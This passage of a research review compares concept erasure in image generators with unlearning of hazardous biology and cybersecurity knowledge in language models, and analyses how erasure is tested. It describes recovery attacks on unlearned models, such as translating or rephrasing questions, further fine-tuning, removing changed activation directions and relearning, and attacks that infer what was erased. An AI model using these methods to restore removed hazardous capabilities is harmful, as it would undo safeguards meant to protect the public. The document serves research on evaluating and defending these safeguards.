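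Barez and colleagues support this with reasoning and examples, but they report no experiment in which an unlearned model rebuilt a dangerous ability. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* gained nothing on hazardous questions from encyclopaedia text, which is some evidence that rebuilding isn't automatic. But those models were small, and the strongest filter had also removed some ordinary biology. A larger model that reasons well might derive much more from the same science, so this result is weak reassurance about the most capable systems.

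Erasing dual-use knowledge, which can help or harm, can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues note that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. A security professional and an attacker may need the same information, and in that case no edit to the weights can remove it for one and keep it for the other. By contrast, erasing Van Gogh's style from an image generator makes nobody less safe.

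Overlap therefore makes a visual concept harder to erase cleanly, and a skill much harder. It also makes the erasure harder to verify. After erasing Van Gogh's style, a tester can prompt for Munch and check whether Munch's style has degraded. Testing the erasure of a skill requires deciding which ordinary knowledge the model should have kept, then checking whether the model can use that knowledge to recover the erased ability.

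### Giving the material back

A user who supplies the erased material no longer depends on what the model's weights store. An example painting contains the brushwork, the colours and the way they go together, so an image model that accepts pictures as input needs little more than a general ability to imitate it, as Lu and colleagues' inpainting tests with *Starry Night* suggest.

A sourdough recipe in the prompt restores less of what was erased. It gives quantities, times and the order of steps, but a beginner with a sticky dough in a cold kitchen also needs someone to explain what went wrong. Whether the model can do that depends on what the erasure left intact. If the model still understands yeast and dough, the recipe is probably enough to make it a competent teacher again, much as abstracts in the prompt were enough for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

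Both kinds of erasure are easier to get around and harder to verify when users can supply the erased material again. The protection that remains depends on how easily people can find that material. Van Gogh's paintings are easy to find online, but some dangerous information is much harder to find, and erasing that information from a model could help most. However, many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers, which a determined user could find and paste into a prompt.

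### Where the two tasks look alike

A visual concept is more complicated than the sourdough comparison suggests. *A Concept is More Than a Word* argues that developers usually define a concept by its name, although people can describe it in many ways. Barack Obama can also be described as "the first Black U.S. president", and a banana as a yellow fruit that monkeys love. Erasing the name leaves the other descriptions, so a rephrased prompt can bring the concept back, much as a reworded question can bring back unlearned knowledge in a language model.

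The paper's remedy, Diversified Unlearning, replaces the bare name with a set of prompts that put the concept in ordinary situations, such as a celebrity waving or shaking hands. It improved the erasure of celebrities by roughly 50% on a GPT-based score and made several existing methods more resistant to three recovery attacks. But when the researchers used such prompts directly in methods that edit cross-attention layers, the model also lost general features such as waving and smiling, so a developer who wants to erase a face also has to decide which features belong to it. The researchers limited the damage by blending the prompts into the concept's embedding.

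A model can also recover an erased visual concept from what it has kept. Petsiuk and Saenko reconstructed erased objects, characters and nudity using concepts that the edits had largely left alone. They attribute this to edits weakening with distance from the erased concept, so that more distant prompts still carry information about it. If so, a model that still draws an erased zebra has mostly kept its knowledge of zebras, rather than constructing one from horses and stripes. CommonCanvas's ability to draw Mickey Mouse is closer to real reconstruction, although its training data included personal photographs of him.

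It is not always easy to recognize a concept in a picture either. Bogen and colleagues note that the test in US copyright law is whether a work is "substantially similar" to a protected one, and that no program can reliably decide this. A model might stop producing pictures that resemble one image of Mickey Mouse but still produce some that resemble another. A parody of Spiderman may be lawful where a plain copy is not, so the purpose of a picture can matter, just as the user's purpose matters with dangerous knowledge.

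Some skills are also easier to check than baking or laboratory work. A tester can run a program a language model wrote and see whether it works, without recruiting anyone to carry out instructions. So the recognition problem is smaller for computer skills than for biology, though testing one program reveals only a small part of what a model can do with a computer.

Some language-model targets resemble styles more than skills. Toxic language is a manner of writing, and a classifier can often recognise it in a single output. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to reduce it in four open models of seven or eight billion parameters. A training objective designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They found that the direction in the activations that signals toxicity changes considerably from layer to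 layer, so they designed an objective that acts on nine layers at once, which reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

Atil and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a family of problems that need different objectives, but their results support this better for toxicity than for knowledge. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by combining how much it unlearned with how much general ability the model kept. On hazardous knowledge, RMU improved that score only in Mistral-7B, from 0.28 to 0.40, and left it almost unchanged in the other three models. An objective that does little for toxicity may therefore do little for hazardous knowledge too. Still, the two targets responded to different treatment in the same language models, so a method's success on one kind of target is weak evidence about another, even without the added difference between text and images.

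## Which evaluation lessons from image models reached tests of hazardous knowledge?

A method's success at erasing a style is weak evidence that it can erase a skill, but lessons about how tests go wrong may transfer more easily. Research on image models has produced six such lessons: evaluators should try inputs other than those used for erasing, fit the test to the method, check neighbouring concepts, examine what the model freely produces, use several independent probes, and check whether the edit itself reveals what it erased.

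Researchers who test language models for hazardous knowledge now do most of this to some degree. Citations, dates and shared authors suggest that they mostly reached the ideas independently of image-model research, although people sometimes learn from work they don't cite.

### Asking in a different way

An edit may cover only the words that researchers used to make it. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased broad categories such as "vehicle" from Stable Diffusion. In six categories, the models still drew members of the category, such as cars, more than 80% of the time when the prompt used the more specific word. The researchers did not have to search for special inputs.

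Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, ran a similar test on WMDP. They tested RMU and LLMU, which in their version combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a term that keeps the model close to the original on other text. They put five answered questions from an unrelated subject before each WMDP question, rephrased the question, or translated it. None of these changes required access to the weights. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with the change that worked best for each model.

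| Subject, model and method | Original model | After unlearning | With the best change | Correct among questions answered, before the change | Correct among questions answered, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 59.4 | 48.6 |
| Biology, Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| Biology, Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 68.9 | 33.3 |
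| Biology, Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| Cyber, Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 51.4 | 46.8 |
| Cyber, Llama 3 8B, RMU | 46.6 | 6.0 | 16.4 | 33.6 | 27.4 |
| Cyber, Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 42.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| Cyber, Zephyr-7B, RMU | 42.0 | 10.6 | 24.1 | 39.8 | 37.3 |

Accuracy rose more than tenfold in two cases, both for Llama 3 8B with LLMU after translation. These multiples exaggerate the gains because the unlearned models started far below the 25% that guessing would score. They often gave no answer, which counted as wrong, and Doshi and Stickland had selected versions that scored under 20%. Even after the seventeenfold rise in cybersecurity, the model scored worse than guessing.

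The last two columns are more informative. The Llama model treated with LLMU answered only about 5% of the biology questions before translation. Afterwards it answered about 77% and got nearly half of those right, so it clearly still had much of the knowledge. The Llama model treated with RMU answered about 36% before translation and about 70% after, but was right only 30% of the time in both cases. Translation made it answer more often, with little sign that it knew more. This difference may be why Łucki and colleagues described the prompting result as a moderate recovery in one place and a failure in another.

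The knowledge was still in the RMU models, though. Doshi and Stickland trained them further on general web text, and the Llama model's biology score returned to 72.0%, slightly above the original's. In most of their tests, 100 steps were enough to restore the score. They didn't give the same training to a model that had never learned the hazardous material, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had gained nothing on hazardous questions from encyclopaedia text, so the web text probably didn't teach the answers. A model that still scores poorly when questions are reworded may therefore retain all the hazardous knowledge.

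Text researchers have adopted this lesson, but they seem to have learned it from other text research. Doshi and Stickland adapted some of their tests, including translation, from Lynch and colleagues' work on the Harry Potter model. None of Doshi and Stickland's 13 references is about image generators.

### Fitting the test to the edit

In 2023, Pham and colleagues' usual search for a learned word failed to recover the concept from a model using Negative Prompt until they adapted the search to that method. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a standard test can miss concepts that remain in a model. Many erasure methods change the cross-attention matrices that turn words into keys and values, which hold only 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in the larger SDXL. A test that searches for prompts reaches the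 model through those same matrices, so it can miss what the rest of the network still encodes.

Deng and colleagues therefore used an audit that Sharma and colleagues had proposed in 2024. It bypasses the prompt by supplying information about the erased concept partway through image generation, then measures whether the model can reconstruct that concept. Methods that blocked adversarial prompts still failed the audit, and the problem grew as more concepts were erased.

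The strongest test of RMU was tailored to its target in a similar way. Łucki and colleagues knew that RMU adds noise to the activations, so they found the directions it had changed and removed them. Their paper also has the clearest citation link from hazardous-knowledge testing to image research, because it cites Sharma and colleagues. But it also cites a 2019 finding that attempts to remove bias from word embeddings had mostly hidden it. Text researchers had therefore met the same problem before anyone built the current image generators, and citing Sharma and colleagues doesn't show that Łucki and colleagues got the idea from the image study.

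Their tests have since become a standard set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) follows them closely. It assumes a tester who has the weights of both the original and unlearned models and some of the unlearning data. It reads answers from intermediate layers, removes the directions that unlearning changed, and fine-tunes on forget-set text, related text and unrelated text. Using the same tests makes results easier to compare, but tests designed for RMU may not suit a method that changes the model in a different way.

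*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes such a method. The researchers sorted the directions in a model's activations by how much the activations vary along each one. They found that common unlearning methods mainly change the few directions with the most variation, and that relearning often reverses over 90% of those changes. In their simplified analysis, the share that relearning reverses along direction k is approximately

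1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variation along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. To take invented numbers, if cT is 1, relearning reverses about 98% of a change along a direction with variation 4, but only about 10% where the variation is 0.1. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), leaves the high-variation directions out of the calculation so that unlearning acts mainly on the others.

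They tested it with Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking disrupts the outputs of certain layers, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters the training updates similarly to MCU.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) | MMLU (%) |
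|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MCU did little on its own, but combined with CIR and MLP Breaking, it kept the model's score within seven points of guessing after retraining and barely affected general knowledge. This is the best result against this test described so far. However, the main results come from tests that use relearning, the attack MCU was designed to resist. A tester who has the original model could also look for the changes along the low-variation directions and try to undo them directly, as Łucki and colleagues did with RMU.

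Text researchers have adopted this lesson only in part. Those trying to break a method usually fit their tests to it, while those proposing one tend to use an existing test. Image research has a related problem, since Deng and colleagues use audit signals to train their erasure method and then use the audit as their main evaluation. They report audit scores 3.84 times better than the strongest competitor's, but a high score is weaker evidence for a method designed around the audit than for one that wasn't.

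### Checking neighbouring concepts

Saha and colleagues built 5,056 prompts by adding sizes, colours and materials to 79 everyday objects. They applied six erasure methods and used four recognition models to judge the pictures. The original model drew the concepts it was supposed to keep about 92% of the time. After erasure this fell to between 53% and 68%, with the largest drops for concepts close to the erased one.

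The edits also made models worse at assigning attributes to the right object. After an edit erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. This attribute leakage rose by 17% to 26% across the edited models.

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used 16 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and looked for similar damage. They measured composition, the ability to draw several objects with the right colours, positions and numbers. They also removed the nudity from prompts, changing "a naked man" to "a man", and scored how well the edited models drew the rewritten prompts. In the table, ADV trains the model against adversarial prompts and ACE is another weight-editing method. Lower FID is better.

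| Method | Nudity removed (%) | FID | Change in composition score (%) | Change in score on rewritten prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 17.87 | | |
| UCE | 93.5 | 18.24 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 18.34 | 0.0 | −14.7 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 17.96 | −10.5 | −9.2 |
| MACE | 89.5 | 18.82 | −16.6 | −36.6 |
| ADV | 100 | 18.48 | −36.6 | −64.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 73.11 | −83.7 | −92.7 |

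FID clearly shows the collapse of EraseDiff but barely changes for ADV, which lost more than a third of its composition score and nearly two-thirds of its score on the prompts closest to the erased material. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between strong erasure and composition, but in their table ACE removed almost all the nudity without lowering the average composition score. ACE did draw the rewritten prompts less well, so it still affected the material closest to what it erased.

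MMLU plays much the same role in evaluating language models as FID does for image models. It covers many subjects, so serious damage to one or two hardly changes the average. Li and colleagues saw this in 2024, when RMU damaged Zephyr-7B's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security but barely changed its MMLU score. Later work has mostly reported the average without the scores for individual subjects.

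Suslik and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B show that an average score can miss a large drop on related topics. The RMU model scored 62.2% on MMLU and the random-noise control 64.6%, and the two scored the same for chat quality. On open questions about topics similar to the erased ones, however, the RMU model scored 44.9% and the control 75.9%.

Few of their 18 topics are sensitive, though. Testing for neighbouring knowledge after hazardous-knowledge unlearning would require ordinary questions in medicine, microbiology or defensive security that are close to the WMDP questions. Komaei Koma and colleagues' rewritten prompts suggest one way to write them, which is to remove the dangerous part from each test question. Tests of hazardous knowledge have so far only partly adopted the lesson of checking neighbouring knowledge. In their WMDP experiments, the MCU researchers measured damage only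 with MMLU and the model's ability to predict encyclopaedia text.

### Reading what the model writes

In image tests, a person or a classifier examines the picture the model made. WMDP instead records which of four options a model picks, and the score can change considerably with the counting rules. Doshi and Stickland tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B on the biology questions, counted missing answers as wrong, and got 14.6%. Łucki and colleagues tested the same model on those questions but took the option to which it gave the highest probability, and got 29.9%. Neither score measures what the model would write in answer to an open question.

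*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows how RMU changes a model's written answers. When asked one WMDP question without answer options, the original Yi-34B gave a fluent explanation, while the RMU version repeated fragments of the question and the word "Answer". Both answered a general question about computing sensibly. The researchers then used GPT-2 to measure how surprising thousands of the answers were. The scores differed clearly between the two models on WMDP questions but were indistinguishable on general ones. A multiple-choice score near 25% would not distinguish a model that guesses from one that can't form a sentence.

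Open-ended questions can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. Suslik and colleagues tuned the unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions, but the erased models did much worse on open-ended ones.

A good score from a judge can also mislead. *BLADE* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, to grade answers about TOFU's invented authors. On the smallest forget set, the proposed method, also called BLADE, scored 0.010 on the forgotten material, where lower is better, compared with 1.335 for gradient ascent. It still scored well on the material it was supposed to retain. But after one pass of further training on the forget set, both BLADE and the strongest competing method did worse.

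Evaluators have most readily tested free output where every answer is harmless. Some have also tested it for hazardous knowledge. Hu and colleagues, for example, had a model rate the replies, but such ratings can be high for fluent text that is wrong. Most WMDP results are still multiple-choice scores, so evaluators of hazardous knowledge have only partly adopted this lesson.

### Using several independent probes

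Language-model research was ahead in using several kinds of test. Lynch and colleagues applied eight kinds to the Harry Potter model in February 2024, 15 months before Lu and colleagues published their set of probes for image models. Łucki and colleagues applied several kinds of test to WMDP in September 2024.

How differently the tests work matters more than how many there are. RMU's noise defeated both linear probes and attempts to read answers from intermediate layers, for the same reason. *Beyond Forgetting* fine-tunes on three kinds of text, which helps separate recall from relearning, but all three would fail against a method designed to resist fine-tuning. Removing activation directions is a more independent check because it can succeed where reading intermediate layers and fine-tuning both fail.

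Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed gradient-based unlearning up to mid-2026 and distinguished three levels of success. At the first level, the model stops expressing the knowledge; at the second, its internal representation of the knowledge is weaker; and at the third, which they call true forgetting, the model matches one retrained without the forget set. They argue that hazardous knowledge requires the third level, because some attackers will have the weights, and that no method they reviewed achieves it.

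They also say that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send queries, and that benchmarks such as WMDP and TOFU measure the first level well but can't certify that the knowledge is gone. Their requirement is reasonable for models with open weights but too strict for a company that keeps its weights secret. Evaluators already have the probes they need, and critical studies of WMDP use them, but a paper can still introduce a new method with only one recovery test.

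### Whether the edit reveals its target

All the recovery attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows what the developer erased. Kaiyuan Deng and Yuchen Li, who led the audit study, and their colleagues drop that assumption in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026). Their attacker has the original weights, the edited weights and a long list of ordinary words. Without generating any images, their program, TRACER, works out which words' internal representations best account for the changes in the weights. It adds words one at a time and stops when the remaining candidates no longer stand out, so it also estimates how many concepts the developer erased.

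TRACER identified the exact set of erased objects every time for most of the 12 methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its lowest score was 94%, for ESD with five objects erased and for another method with ten. Comparing pictures made before and after erasure worked much less well, partly because erasure also changes how the model draws other things. Given a list of 1,000 names, that approach found a single object erased by ESD in 82% of cases, but only 16.2% of the targets when ESD had erased five.

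These results come from lists of common objects, and the erased word had to be in the vocabulary. Hazardous biology isn't a single word, and RMU's forget set consists of long documents, so the results don't show that a similar comparison would reveal which biological facts a developer had targeted.

In June 2025, Chen and colleagues had already trained small classifiers to tell an original language model from one that had unlearned WMDP material with RMU or NPO. The classifiers did this with over 90% accuracy even from responses to unrelated questions, and they worked better with the model's internal activations than with its text alone. They detected that a model had unlearned something but didn't identify what it had unlearned.

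In September 2026, a month before TRACER, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues went further in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. They assumed an attacker who can only send questions and read replies, and who knows some questions the model is still supposed to answer. Several unlearning methods teach a model to refuse, and an unusual pattern of refusals about one person or relationship can reveal what was unlearned. Their program found the forgotten names with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. None of their three benchmarks, which included TOFU, involved hazardous knowledge.

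Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. A suspicious refusal can reveal that link even if the model never states it. A developer who unlearns WMDP biology has less to hide, because the general topic is usually public. Chen and colleagues describe a different risk with open weights, where someone could use the traces of unlearning to identify unlearned models and focus on recovering the missing knowledge. The traces might also show which details a developer considered most dangerous, though none of these studies tested that.

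This lesson can't have passed from the October 2026 image study to text, because both text papers are older. The text papers could have influenced the image study, but Deng and colleagues cite neither. Some researchers have worked in both fields. Yimeng Zhang, one of Chen's co-authors, led the work on AdvUnlearn, and another, Sijia Liu, also worked on SalUn.

### What a sample of 2026 papers reports

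The table below lists the main tests in seven 2026 papers that propose an erasure or unlearning method, four for images and three for text. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), not discussed above, adds small adapters that act mainly when the network's activations point in directions linked to the unwanted concept. The sample is small and chosen by hand, and some papers may report more tests in their appendices.

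| Paper | What it erases | Main tests for damage | Main recovery tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (images) | Objects, styles, explicit content | Image quality | Adversarial prompts and the audit that bypasses the prompt |
| Gong and colleagues (images) | Sensitive concepts, including explicit content | FID | None among the headline results |
| Xiang and colleagues, *VisualErase* (images) | Styles and other concepts | FID | Seven attacks, including a text-free probe |
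| Chatthee and colleagues (images) | Several kinds of concept | Neighbouring concepts | Searched prompts and learned words, for nudity |
| Suslik and colleagues (text) | 18 topics | Similar topics, MMLU, chat quality | Relearning from paragraphs about the topic |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (text) | WMDP biology and cybersecurity, dates of events | MMLU, prediction of encyclopaedia text | Retraining on some facts and testing others |
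| *BLADE* (text) | Invented authors | Judged answers on retained material | Relearning from the forget set |

Both fields commonly test whether erased material can be recovered, but they favour different tests. The main tests in the image papers leave the weights unchanged and look for another way to reach the concept, while those in the text papers train the model further. A method can therefore look robust in its own field without facing the other field's usual test. When Suriyakumar and colleagues trained image models further on harmless pictures, concepts that several methods had erased came back, and text added to the input restored much of the RMU model's WMDP score.

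One paper on image models and one on language models test closely related material, but the only paper here that uses WMDP relies on general measures. Tests of related material may be easier to write for novels and paintings than for dangerous biology, where questions close to the erased material might be sensitive.

Image researchers have borrowed methods from language-model research more visibly than tests. Lee and colleagues applied RMU to image generators, for example, but the image work described here has no direct counterpart to Deeb and Roger's held-out test. Researchers could build one by erasing many unrelated faces from a model, retraining it on pictures of some of them and checking whether it could generate the others again.
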